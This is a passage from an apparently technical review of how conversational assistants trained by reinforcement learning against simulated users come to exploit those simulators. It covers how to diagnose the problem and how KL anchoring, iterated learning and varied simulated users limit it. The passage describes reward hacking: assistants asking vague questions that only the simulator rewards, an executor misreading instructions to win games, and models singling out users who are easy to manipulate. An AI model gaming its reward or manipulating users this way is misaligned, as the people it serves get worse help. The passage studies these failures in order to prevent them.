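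This works less well for whole conversations. As Zhou, Hsu and colleagues point out, a recorded session doesn't determine the right user reply to a new assistant that behaves differently. A traveller who wrote "yes, the second one" was answering a question about a specific list. If the new assistant asks something else, the recording doesn't contain a reply to it. Discarding such cases would bias the test, because questions nobody has asked before include the strange ones that an overfitted assistant is most likely to have learned.

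One way to avoid the simulator's influence is to keep the human side fixed and have the assistant write only one reply. WildBench, a benchmark that Suh and colleagues used, does this with 1,024 real conversations. The assistant sees everything up to the user's last message and writes the next response, which judges compare with a checklist. No simulator can distort the conversation, but the assistant never receives an answer to any question it asks. The test can therefore catch an odd or unnecessary question but can't measure how much the answer would have helped.

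Human answers are most useful for checking the few questions that an audit has flagged. A developer can collect these answers from people who have similar goals and haven't seen the simulator's replies.

### A study with people

Only a live study measures $J_{\text{real}}$. A common design has people use two assistants without knowing which is which and say which they prefer. If training made no difference, each should win about 50% of the time. The number of judgements needed to distinguish a true win rate of 58% from 50% is

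$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42}\right)^2}{(0.58 - 0.50)^2} \approx 304$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With only 100 judgements, a real eight-point advantage would usually go undetected.

The formula assumes independent judgements. Someone who likes short answers will probably prefer the same assistant every time, so five judgements from one person carry less information than one each from five people. The correction is the same as for correlated simulators. If each person gives $m$ judgements and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the study needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements. The last two columns below assume five judgements per person and a correlation of 0.2.

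| True win rate | Independent judgements needed | Total at five per person | People needed at five per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,409 | 282 |
| 58% | 305 | 548 | 110 |
| 65% | 85 | 153 | 31 |

Repeated judgements still reduce the number of people to recruit, here to 110 rather than 305. But analysing all 548 judgements as if they were independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Suh and colleagues avoided this by calculating their margins of error from whole conversations rather than single choices.

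The participants' task matters as much as their number. Someone with a printed list of hotel requirements can read out the next item when asked a general question, much like the over-helpful simulator. Participants should preferably have a real need, or read the task description and then put it away. The study should also measure whether the booking met the traveller's needs, because people may prefer the assistant that asks less and only discover on arrival that the hotel entrance has steps they can't manage.

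Results from real users can also show how far to trust the simulator next time. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares ratings from simulated and real users for single conversations, for groups of similar tasks and for each assistant overall. A simulator could rank the assistants correctly overall while being wrong about most individual conversations. Such a simulator would be good enough for choosing between assistants but a poor basis for training, where the reward depends on individual conversations.

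### Telling the causes apart

An assistant can do worse than expected with people for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. The tests separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. In the table, "gain" means the improvement over the untrained assistant under the same conditions.

| Cause | New tasks, same simulator | Different simulator | Same conversations, different judge | People |
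|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of the simulator | Gain remains | Gain shrinks or reverses, unless the quirk is shared | Gain remains | Gain shrinks or reverses |
| Ordinary overfitting to the training tasks | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Weak reward judge | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks |
| Simulator that is merely easier | Gain remains | Scores shift, but the ranking remains | Gain remains | Scores are lower, but the gain remains |

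The hotel example shows why the last row requires testing the untrained assistant. Suppose the untrained assistant already asks four specific questions. It scores 4.0 with the generous simulated traveller and 3.2 with people. Training against that simulator changes neither score, so the gap stays at 0.8. Training against the over-helpful traveller widens the gap from zero to 2.8. A developer who measured only the trained assistants would see two gaps and might try to repair both simulators, though the assistant learned a bad habit from only one of them.

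Rescoring saved conversations with a new judge is the easiest way to check the original judge, because it requires no new conversations. The new judge should differ substantially from the original. Kim and colleagues found that a language model judge overestimates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks an answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. Where possible, a plain check, such as counting the requirements recovered, is better than another model's opinion.

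*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* varies the simulator and the source of the reward in separate training runs. This can show which of the two is responsible for a gain, but it requires a training run for each combination. All the trained assistants did better than the untrained one, and those trained with the paper's own simulators satisfied the most checklist requirements. The final test used checklists rather than people, so it doesn't show which combination people would prefer.

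Exploitation is hardest to distinguish from narrow practice, where the assistant has trained on too few kinds of reply. In both cases, the assistant scores well with the training simulator and worse with others, as in *LOGIGEN*. Changing a single rule in the training simulator can help separate the two. If the score collapses when the simulator stops rewarding vague questions, the assistant was relying on that quirk. If the score drops only when replies become shorter or less tidy in general, narrow practice is the more likely cause, and training with more varied simulated users may be enough to fix it.

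## Anchoring the assistant to human language

When an assistant overfits to its simulated user, it drifts away from how people talk or how they understand each other. Anchoring keeps the assistant close to human language during training. The anchor is usually a frozen copy of the assistant from before reinforcement learning, or the human text it first learned from. Most anchoring methods come from research on language drift. They work fairly well against broken grammar and altered word meanings, but exploits phrased in ordinary English are harder to prevent.

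### The KL penalty

The most common anchor is a charge on the reward. Before training, the developer freezes a copy of the assistant to serve as the reference model. Each time the assistant writes a reply, the training program calculates how probable that reply is under the current policy, $\pi$, and under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then replaces the reward $R$ with a net reward:

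$$\text{net reward} = R - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{reply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{reply})}$$

A reply that training has made ten times more probable costs 2.3β, while a reply that has become less probable earns a bonus. The number β sets the price. Averaged over the assistant's replies, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, so the assistant is now maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

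*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that, without a KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring reply, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. In practice, the model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

With the penalty, the best policy keeps some of the reference model's variety. It has to give every reply the same net reward, because otherwise moving some probability to a reply with a higher one would be an improvement. Setting the net reward equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

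$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(R(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $y$ is a reply and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards from human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness, but notes that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective.

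Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can fail. The target distribution of replies can be wrong, or it can be right but training doesn't reach it. Exploitation is the first kind of failure. If $R$ comes from a flawed simulated user, the formula for the target includes the flaw, and a better algorithm will only reproduce it more exactly.

### The hotel example with a penalty

Suppose the reference model asks the general question, "Anything else I should know?", 5% of the time and a specific question the other 95%. With the over-helpful simulated traveller, the general question gets a reward of 1.0 and a specific one gets 0.8. If all wordings within a style of question get the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so each style can count as a single choice.

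The odds of the general question are then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{1.0 - 0.8}{\beta}\right)$$

At β = 0.1 the second factor is 7.4, so the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.39, a share of 28%. The general question is then 5.6 times more common than before and incurs a penalty of 0.17, while specific questions are slightly rarer and receive a bonus of 0.03. Both have a net reward of 0.83, so training stops there.

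The last two columns below give the average number of requirements the assistant recovers with four questions. As before, the general question recovers only 0.3 of a requirement from a person.

| β | Share of general questions | Score with the simulator | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 5% | 3.24 | 3.10 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 3.42 | 2.64 |
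| 0.05 | 74% | 3.79 | 1.72 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 4.00 | 1.20 |

The penalty reduces the harm at every setting, but training against this simulator is still never worthwhile, because the untrained assistant does best with people. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a setting that was safe in one study may be too weak in another.

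### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

An anchor can preserve some properties of language but not others. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, showed this with a translation game. One program translates a French caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first program's reward rises with the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. Both programs had already learned to translate, so their shared language started as English, but the basic reward did not require it to stay English.

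Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the reward. One was the English sentence's probability under a separate language model, a measure of fluency. The other, visual grounding, measured how well the sentence matched the captioned photograph. The BLEU scores below measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The English score shows how much the language drifted, and the German score shows success at the task.

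| Reward for the French–English program | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None (before joint training) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| None (only its partner learns) | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Task | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task and grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task, fluency and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With only the task reward, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. In one run, the programs came to use "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child", although no training text connected the two words.

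The fluency reward prevented most of the damage, but it favors any likely sentence, whether or not it is a translation. Lee and colleagues give the example of "democracy is a political system" as a message about two elephants and a lion. In the actual runs, the program overused common words and quotation marks, and a few words still changed meaning. Its English was slightly more probable than the English of the program with grounding, but further from the human translations.

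Grounding added only two points to the English score, and repeated runs of the same method typically differed by one to two points. Lee and colleagues did find this gain statistically significant when they compared individual sentences. Training the language model behind the fluency reward on image captions instead of encyclopedia articles had a larger effect, raising the English score to about 25 without any pictures. An anchor therefore works better when its human text resembles the task.

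A clarifying question usually has no picture to match. The nearest equivalent may be a checklist of missing details, like the one Zhao and colleagues used to score questions. It can show that a question is relevant, but not that a person would understand it as intended.

### Continuing to learn from human examples

A developer can also keep training the assistant on human text during reinforcement learning. The program then minimises

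$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \times \text{imitation loss}$$

where the imitation loss is high if the assistant gives human sentences a low probability. This works in a different direction from the KL penalty. The KL penalty charges the assistant for writing things the reference model would rarely write, whereas the imitation loss charges it for no longer being able to write what people do.

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, call this family of methods supervised self-play. They compared several training schedules in two games where a listener identifies an object or picture from a speaker's description. They wanted the listener to understand someone using the target language, which was English captions in the picture game and an artificial code in the object game.

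Learning from examples before practising worked better than the reverse. Lowe and colleagues illustrate the reason with a small version of the game, with examples for only some of the words. Agents that began with the examples worked out sensible meanings for the remaining words during practice, because the game could succeed only if each word meant something different. Agents that practised first invented a complete code of their own. Learning from the examples then corrected a few words without changing the rest, so two words could end up with the same meaning.

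But in the picture game, a single round of examples followed by practice alone did much worse than alternating between the two. With alternation, the listener's success with human captions usually fell after each round of practice and recovered after the next round of examples. Fine-tuning an assistant on human conversations before reinforcement learning is therefore a good start, but its effect doesn't last. The differences among the alternating schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold elsewhere. They tested the listeners on recorded captions, not in games with people.

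### Copy, train, imitate, repeat

Seeded iterated learning needs human text only at the start. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, adapted it from a theory that regular patterns in human languages survive because each generation has to learn the language from a limited number of examples. The procedure starts with a model, called the student, that has already learned a human language.

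1. The training program copies the student. The copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher trains on the task with its partner for a limited number of steps.
3. The teacher writes messages for many training situations.
4. The student learns to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. The partner adjusts to the student, and the cycle repeats from the improved student.

The student never receives the task reward directly and learns about the task only from the teacher's messages. During the short imitation phase, it should pick up regular usage more easily than accidental quirks.

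In the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. After most imitation phases, the student's English was more fluent than its teacher's, which supports the explanation. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score soon dropped sharply. The method had held back drift while it ran but had not removed the agents' incentive to drift.

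Training also has to alternate between the task and imitation phases at the right pace. In a simpler game, the teacher learned too little during short task phases, but its language drifted during long ones, and the student then imitated the drifted language.

Lu and colleagues compared seeded iterated learning with supervised self-play. When α, the weight on the supervised loss, was 0.1, supervised self-play learned the task about as well, but its English drifted. Raising α to 1 and then to 5 stopped the drift but left the German score 0.9 and then 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning.

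A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found weaknesses in both supervised self-play and seeded iterated learning. With supervised self-play, the English score held for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. At the same point in training, the changes that would improve the task began to conflict with those that would improve imitation. One likely reason is that the human text came from translated talks while the task used captions. A larger α only delayed the collapse and made the task score worse. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its model gave real human translations a lower probability.

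The combined method adds human text to the teacher's training, while the student still imitates the teacher. It avoided the collapse and had the best English score of the methods compared, although supervised self-play still modelled human translations better. Training was unstable when the human text was added to the student's training data instead. This evidence comes only from automatic scores in one translation game between small models, so it shows that the methods preserve English but not that people would find the resulting models easier to work with.

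### Anchors with human listeners

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their anchors on people, in the game where a listener picks one of two cartoon scenes. They also introduced reranking. They trained a captioning model on human captions, then froze it. For each scene, the model wrote 20 candidate captions, and a small scoring program chose one. Only the scoring program learned from the reward.

In the most successful version, the score is the probability that the captioning model would write that sentence about the scene, multiplied by the scoring program's estimate of the probability that a listener would pick the right scene after reading it.

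The speakers below each trained together with a listener. People then gave 400 answers for each speaker, and guessing would score 50%.

| Speaker | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no task training | 77% | 78% |
| Task training, no anchor | 82% | 62% |
| Task training with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Task training mixed with captions, low weight | 94% | 71% |
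| Task training mixed with captions, high weight | 90% | 69% |
| Reranking, reward only | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking with the two probabilities | 83% | 86% |

Task training without an anchor lowered the speaker's score with people by 16 points. The KL penalty recovered only seven of those points, and mixing in captions recovered about as many, so both anchored speakers still did worse with people than a speaker with no task training. Only the last reranker was significantly better than the plain captioning model.

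The penalty restored fluency. The average log-probability of a message under a language model was −442 without the penalty and −11.8 with it, close to the −8.6 of the original captioning model. Some of the remaining errors were in meaning, such as a caption that put Mike on top of the tent when he wasn't. As in the translation game, the anchor mostly protected the form of the sentences.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. The speaker trained with it saw only the scene it had to describe, while the rerankers saw both scenes and could choose a caption that distinguished them. The listener's learning also caused some of the harm. When Lazaridou and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen listener, the KL speaker's success with people rose from 69% to 75%, still below the captioning model's 78%. The best reranker's score barely changed, from 86% to 87%.

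Reranking works only if the fixed model proposes a good sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a more general language model, whose suggestions may not suit the situation. Reranking also leaves room for an exploit in clarifying questions. If the fixed model writes "Anything else I should know?" 5% of the time, at least one of 20 candidates will be that question in 64% of turns. A scoring program that had learned from the over-helpful traveller would pick it whenever it appeared. With five candidates, the question would appear in only 23% of turns, so using fewer candidates limits the exploit, much as β does, but also leaves fewer good questions to choose from.

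### Resets and moving anchors

Later work mostly changes where the anchor is or when it applies. Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, lets the model train freely for a while and then pulls it back. The method keeps a running average of the model's weights that favors recent values. At intervals, it replaces the model with this average and restarts the average from the original model. The average retains part of what the model learned, so performance recovers quickly after a reset.

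The method reached higher rewards with less drift in the same number of steps. The tests included a small version of the translation game, writing positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters. None of the tests used a simulated user. A reset removes part of a bad habit, but if the simulated user still rewards the habit, the assistant can relearn it in the next stretch of training.

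Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, instead update the reference model during training. Their methods train on a fixed set of preference judgements, without new conversations. They report that this reduced overoptimisation, the fall in quality that can follow when a model moves too far from its starting point. Their models kept performing well even far from it.

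This result may not carry over to a flawed simulator. In the hotel example, suppose β is 0.5 and the developer replaces the reference with the current assistant whenever training settles. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of the general question by 1.49. Its share reaches 28% after five rounds and 74% after ten, the same as with a fixed reference and a β of 0.1 or 0.05 respectively. A moving reference therefore slows an exploit but doesn't limit how far it can eventually spread.

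Some recent training runs have no KL penalty. Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with the DAPO algorithm, and their stated objective has no term for distance from a reference model. It does include clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing a word's probability. Clipping makes training steadier, but many small updates in the same direction can still move the assistant far from where it started.

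Leaving out the penalty is reasonable when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, because a model that solves more problems is better, however far it has moved from its starting point. With a simulated user, a high score is weaker evidence that the model has improved, so there is more reason to keep the penalty.

### An exploit in ordinary words

The main limit of these methods is that they measure wording, and an exploit can use ordinary wording. For example, the reference model already outputs "Anything else I should know?" one time in 20, so the average KL penalty for always outputting it is β × ln 20, or 3.0β. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.15, less than the 0.2 in reward that the question gains with the simulator.

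If the reference would write a garbled question once in a billion times and the simulated traveller answers it just as fully, the garbled question's share after training at the same β would be about one in 70 million, while the general question's would be 74%. Anchors should also work fairly well against unusual phrasings that draw hints from a simulated user. The assistant in *LOGIGEN* may have learned such phrasings.

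The problem is worse if the reference model already uses the exploit often. Deng and colleagues observe that language models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless training rewards informative ones. If the reference model asked the general question 30% of the time, that question's share would rise to 76% at β = 0.1, instead of 28%.

Two experiments support this argument because the agents drifted even though the wording was completely fixed. In Lazaridou and colleagues' test, the speaker could only choose among human-written captions. Jacob and colleagues trained two agents to play a strategy game together. An instructor chose one of the 500 most common instructions from human games, and an executor moved the units. Both learned from winning and losing.

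Every instruction was in ordinary English, but the executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so the misreading helped win games. The executor and its instructor won 65.7% of their games, but the same executor won only 48.4% with an instructor that had only imitated people. That instructor also had a weaker strategy, so only part of the drop is due to changed meanings.

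Both experiments trained the partner too, so they don't show how well an anchor works against a quirk that a frozen simulated user had from the start. Deng and colleagues' repeated question was such a quirk, and it was good English, but they trained without a KL penalty. A direct test would train two assistants with the same over-helpful customer, one with the penalty and one without, and count the vague questions each asks. None of these studies made that comparison, so for now the case against anchors here is based mainly on the arithmetic.

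### The case for a strong anchor

The same formula shows that a strong anchor limits every exploit, including those nobody has noticed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common as it was in the reference model. At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4. In the hotel example, where the rewards are only 0.2 apart, the general question's share then rises only from 5% to 7%, even if the developer doesn't know that the traveller is over-helpful. At β = 0.1, however, the general limit is about 22,000, which is too high to give much protection.

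The drawback is that useful habits spread no faster than harmful ones. Suppose the assistant discovers a better specific question that recovers 1.0 requirements from both the simulator and people, and that the reference asks 5% of the time. Its share would follow the same path of 7%, 28% and 74%. At β = 0.5, the score with people would rise from 3.24 to 3.26 out of a possible 4.0, so the setting that contained the exploit would also prevent nearly all the learning.

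An anchor can improve task performance. In Lee and colleagues' game, fluency and grounding raised the German score by more than three points, perhaps because they left fewer possible languages to search. A moderate anchor can also separate good habits from bad ones if the good ones earn clearly more reward. At β = 0.2, a habit that earns 0.2 more than the alternative would rise from 5% to 13%, while one that earns 0.6 more would rise to 51%. The danger is greatest when exploiting a quirk of the simulator earns about as much reward as real skill.

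Before training, a developer can predict how often the assistant will ask a suspicious question under a given anchor by counting how often the reference model asks it, estimating how much more reward it gets with the simulator, and putting both numbers into the formula. If the predicted share is too high, changing the reference may be better than raising β. Fine-tuning the reference on conversations where the general question makes up only 1% of questions would reduce its share at β = 0.1 from 28% to 7%, without holding back other improvements.

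Correcting the simulator has a larger effect, but someone has to find the quirk first. If the simulated traveller reveals nothing in response to the general question, as under Deng and colleagues' strict prompt, the question's share falls to about 1% at β = 0.5 and to almost nothing at 0.1.

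## Training with many different simulated users

An anchor limits how far an assistant can move towards any habit, good or bad. Population training, or training with many different partners, changes how much reward a habit gets. If only some simulated users share a quirk, exploiting it gets less reward on average, and asking a question that works on everyone may get more.

### How much variety is enough

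Suppose a fraction $f$ of the simulated travellers are over-helpful and the rest answer as people do. "Anything else I should know?" recovers 1.0 requirements from an over-helpful traveller and 0.3 from a realistic one, while a specific question recovers 0.8 from either. The general question earns more on average when

$$f + 0.3(1 - f) > 0.8$$

which means that $f$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. So if at least 30% of the travellers are realistic, training favours specific questions, even if the developer has never noticed the quirk.

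This calculation assumes that the assistant treats everyone alike, but a language model can adapt during a conversation. It could open with the general question, repeat it until it fails, and then switch to specific questions. If a realistic traveller mentions a requirement 30% of the time and otherwise says "no", this probing policy recovers 4.0 requirements from an over-helpful traveller and 2.49 from a realistic one.

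| Share of over-helpful travellers | Four general questions | Four specific questions | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (same as people) | 1.20 | 3.20 | 2.49 |
| 25% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 2.87 |
| 50% | 2.60 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| 75% | 3.30 | 3.20 | 3.62 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 3.20 | 4.00 |

Probing beats asking specific questions once about 47% of the travellers are over-helpful, so varying the simulated users protects the assistant less than the 71% figure suggests. Williams and colleagues' models similarly learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who were easy to manipulate. Still, probing does less harm to people than asking only general questions.

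Whether the partners' quirks are independent also matters more than how many partners there are. Suppose each base model (the language model underneath a simulator) independently has a 50% chance of being over-helpful, and the assistant can't probe. Training with one simulator then fails half the time. With five different base models, training fails only if at least four are over-helpful, which happens 19% of the time. Five personas on one base model will probably all share the quirk or all lack it, so the risk stays near 50%.

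If 90% of base models are over-helpful, using five of them instead of one raises the risk slightly, from 90% to 92%. This case is worrying because, as *MIMESIS* points out, most simulators run on models trained to be helpful assistants, which tends to make them cooperative, explicit and alike.

### Early experiments with many partners

Researchers first trained bots in populations to keep them from developing private languages. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2019), question bots and answer bots discussed images, as in Das and colleagues' game, but each bot talked to several partners. A private code is less useful if the next partner doesn't know it. Human judges found the resulting conversations more relevant and coherent, and the bots did the task as well as before.

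Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their example of the problem, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, but players from separately trained pairs will usually choose different levers. Other-play randomly relabels the interchangeable levers during training, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever, which a stranger can also single out.

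The method also improved scores in the card game Hanabi when the partners were people. But it requires the developer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and over-helpful answers are not interchangeable with realistic ones.

Two studies of the video game Overcooked reached different conclusions about the value of human data. Both used a simplified version in which two players share a kitchen and prepare soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves, or in a population that learned together, did very well with each other. When paired with a program that imitated human play, they did worse than agents designed to play with that program. Tests with people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

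*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained many partners separately, saved copies of each at several stages of training, and then trained a new agent with all of them. The early copies played badly, so the agent also had to learn to work with unskilled partners. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred it as a partner. The agents that learned together had many partners too, so having many partners wasn't enough to match its results.

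In the closest early test for conversation, *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained assistants to help people find a restaurant. They used four simulated users, two driven by rules and two by neural networks. After training, each assistant had ten conversations with each of five people.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Success with people |
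|---|---|---|
| Rules, with template replies | 97.5% | 76% |
| Rules, with replies retrieved from a collection | 90.0% | 84% |
| Neural network, with template replies | 99.0% | 34% |
| GPT language model | 82.0% | 58% |
| All four, chosen equally often | 91.6% on average | 92% |

The assistant with the best training score had the lowest score with people. The mixture beat the best single simulator by only 46 successes to 42, which could be chance. Its more certain advantage is that the developer didn't have to guess which simulator to use. A wrong guess could have reduced success with people to 34%. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also gave more training time to the simulators the assistant performed worst with. It learned faster, but its score with people was again 92%.

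These four simulators worked quite differently, so they were less likely to share quirks than four made by prompting one language model. But adding simulators can also add errors. Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) warn in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that the mistakes of learned user models can spread into the assistant's policy.

### Six sources of variety

Developers now have several ways to vary a simulated user, and each leaves something unchanged.

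| Source of variety | What it changes | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Wording, and sometimes whether the user discloses something | The most likely reply |
| Personas | Tone, patience and pace of disclosure | Habits the persona doesn't mention |
| Different base models | Many small habits | Helpfulness learned as an assistant |
| Verbalised sampling | Which of several plausible replies the user gives | The model's idea of what is plausible |
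| Earlier checkpoints | Skill and strategy | Habits of the starting model |
| Simulators that learn alongside the assistant | Behaviour throughout training | Whatever the simulators' own reward favours |

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, and it was enough to keep the assistant in *LOGIGEN* from deteriorating with an unfamiliar simulator. But it may not remove a strong quirk. Suppose a simulator reveals a requirement in response to the general question 95% of the time at a temperature of 1. If the decision were a single random choice, a temperature of 2 would lower this to 81%, and the general question would still earn slightly more reward than a specific one. A language model may also write nonsense at such a high temperature. *LOGIGEN* presents temperature as only a first step and also suggests mixing base models, adding personas and having users interrupt.

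### Simulator collapse

Yu and colleagues argue that assistants overfit to a single frozen simulator because of "simulator collapse". A language model is mode-collapsed if it keeps giving one typical kind of reply when many others are plausible. Strategies that exploit this kind of reply work poorly with other simulators and with real users.

Collapse can do harm even if the typical reply is realistic. Suppose 60% of travellers would answer a fourth question and 40% would give up. A simulator that always behaves like the majority will always answer, so the assistant learns that asking a fourth question loses no users, when in practice it would lose 40% of them.

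Verbalised sampling changes how the simulator chooses its reply without any retraining. The simulator writes out several possible replies with a probability for each, and the program draws one. If the assistant asks "Anything else I should know?", the simulated traveller might list "No, that's all" at 50%, "I'd like a quiet room" at 30% and "How late can I check in?" at 20%. A model that always gives the same reply may still include less typical ones when it has to write a list. But the probabilities are the model's own estimates, so the list could still contain too many helpful answers.

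Co-training replaces the frozen simulator with a population of simulators that learn alongside the assistant. Yu and colleagues tested verbalised sampling and co-training on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, where one side tries to persuade the other to donate to charity; τ²-Bench; and CooperBench, which involves cooperation on coding tasks. Compared with training against a single simulator, verbalised sampling raised success with held-out simulators by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%. They found a similar gain in a study with people. Both methods also preserved the variety in the assistant's strategies, which training with one simulator reduced.

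This is the most direct evidence that variety helps a conversational assistant trained by reinforcement learning, because the gain carried over to people. The percentages are the best results, so the typical gain was smaller. The benchmarks also measure persuasion and completed tasks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the assistant asked better questions. Verbalised sampling seems the sensible method for a developer to try first, since it achieved much of the improvement without training any simulators.

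### Evolving personas

Personas written by hand tend to reflect the developer's idea of a difficult user, and simulators often exaggerate them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a program to search for better ones. Its method, Persona Policies, adds instructions about how the simulated user communicates without changing the user's goal.

1. A short computer program proposes a group of personas for a task, such as a distracted commuter and a forgetful elder, and expands each into detailed instructions. The program starts from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity.
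2. A simulated user plays each persona in a conversation with a fixed assistant.
3. The search converts the user's side of each conversation into 19 measurements, such as message length and how often the user pushes back.
4. It scores the group on two things. A classifier estimates how likely each conversation is to be human, and a coverage score measures how closely the group matches the spread of real users. Coverage is low if every persona is simply angry.
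5. A language model reads the scores and some of the best and worst conversations, then rewrites the program. The cycle repeats up to 70 times.

The final personas contain practical instructions, such as answering only one requested field at a time. That rule would stop an assistant from getting all the information with one long question.

In a blind test, 16 people judged the user's side of 87 retail conversations. They labelled the evolved personas human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator. But the automatic scores show that a simulator can sound human without disclosing information as people do.

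| Measure | Retail, default | Retail, evolved | General chat, default | General chat, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability that the user is human | 11% | 78% | 7% | 99% |
| Match with people on disclosure (of 100) | 57.5 | 89.8 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| Match with people on clarification (of 100) | 35.7 | 70.4 | 36.7 | 35.2 |

In retail, all three measures improved greatly. In general chat, the personas fooled the classifier almost completely, but their disclosure and clarification became slightly less human. The search may have exploited the classifier, much as an assistant can exploit a simulator. A developer training an assistant to ask questions should therefore check disclosure separately.

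To test the effect on assistants, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 31-billion-parameter model on successful conversations with the default simulator, and another on a mixture that included conversations with the evolved personas. In tests with four difficult simulated users, training on the mixture raised the success rate by a relative 17% on retail tasks and 8% on retail and airline tasks combined.

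In 239 conversations with 36 people, success rose from 29.5% to 36.4%, and the share of conversations with unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. The success gain of 6.9 percentage points (23% in relative terms) could be chance, because a simple comparison with roughly 120 conversations per assistant has a margin of error of about 12 points. But a comparison that accounted for the task found that the odds of success had doubled.

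The interface also partly shaped what participants disclosed, since it revealed facts gradually and used a language model to suggest what to say next. Because the assistants learned by imitating successful conversations, they had little opportunity to discover and exploit a persona's quirks. The study therefore supports training on varied examples, but doesn't show that personas prevent exploitation during reinforcement learning.

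### When variety did not help

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested whether practice with less informative users prepares an assistant for them. They replaced sentences in a cooperative simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]" at a fixed rate of up to 40%. The user's goal and knowledge stayed the same. Some assistants trained only with complete replies, some only with incomplete ones, and some with both.

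On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, the 4-billion-parameter assistant trained with complete replies succeeded 74.6% of the time when 40% of the user's sentences were missing. The same-sized assistant trained with a mixture of users succeeded 77.8% of the time, but three runs of one set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points. Across two benchmarks and two model sizes, Bao and colleagues found no reliable benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with users who gave incomplete replies. A smaller assistant trained on mixtures lost 9 to 11 points with users who said everything.

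Telling the assistant to ask more questions didn't help much either. On ToolWOZ, one prompt made it ask five times as often after a missing sentence, but success barely changed. The assistant needed to know which detail was missing, so Bao and colleagues had it keep a hidden note of what the task required and what it still had to find out. The training algorithm compared turns with matching notes from different conversations, so it could reward useful questions directly.

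A 4-billion-parameter assistant trained this way with users who gave complete replies scored 80.8% when tested with users who gave incomplete ones. Ordinary training with incomplete replies led to a score of 74.8%. In this experiment, better feedback about individual turns helped more than varied users did.

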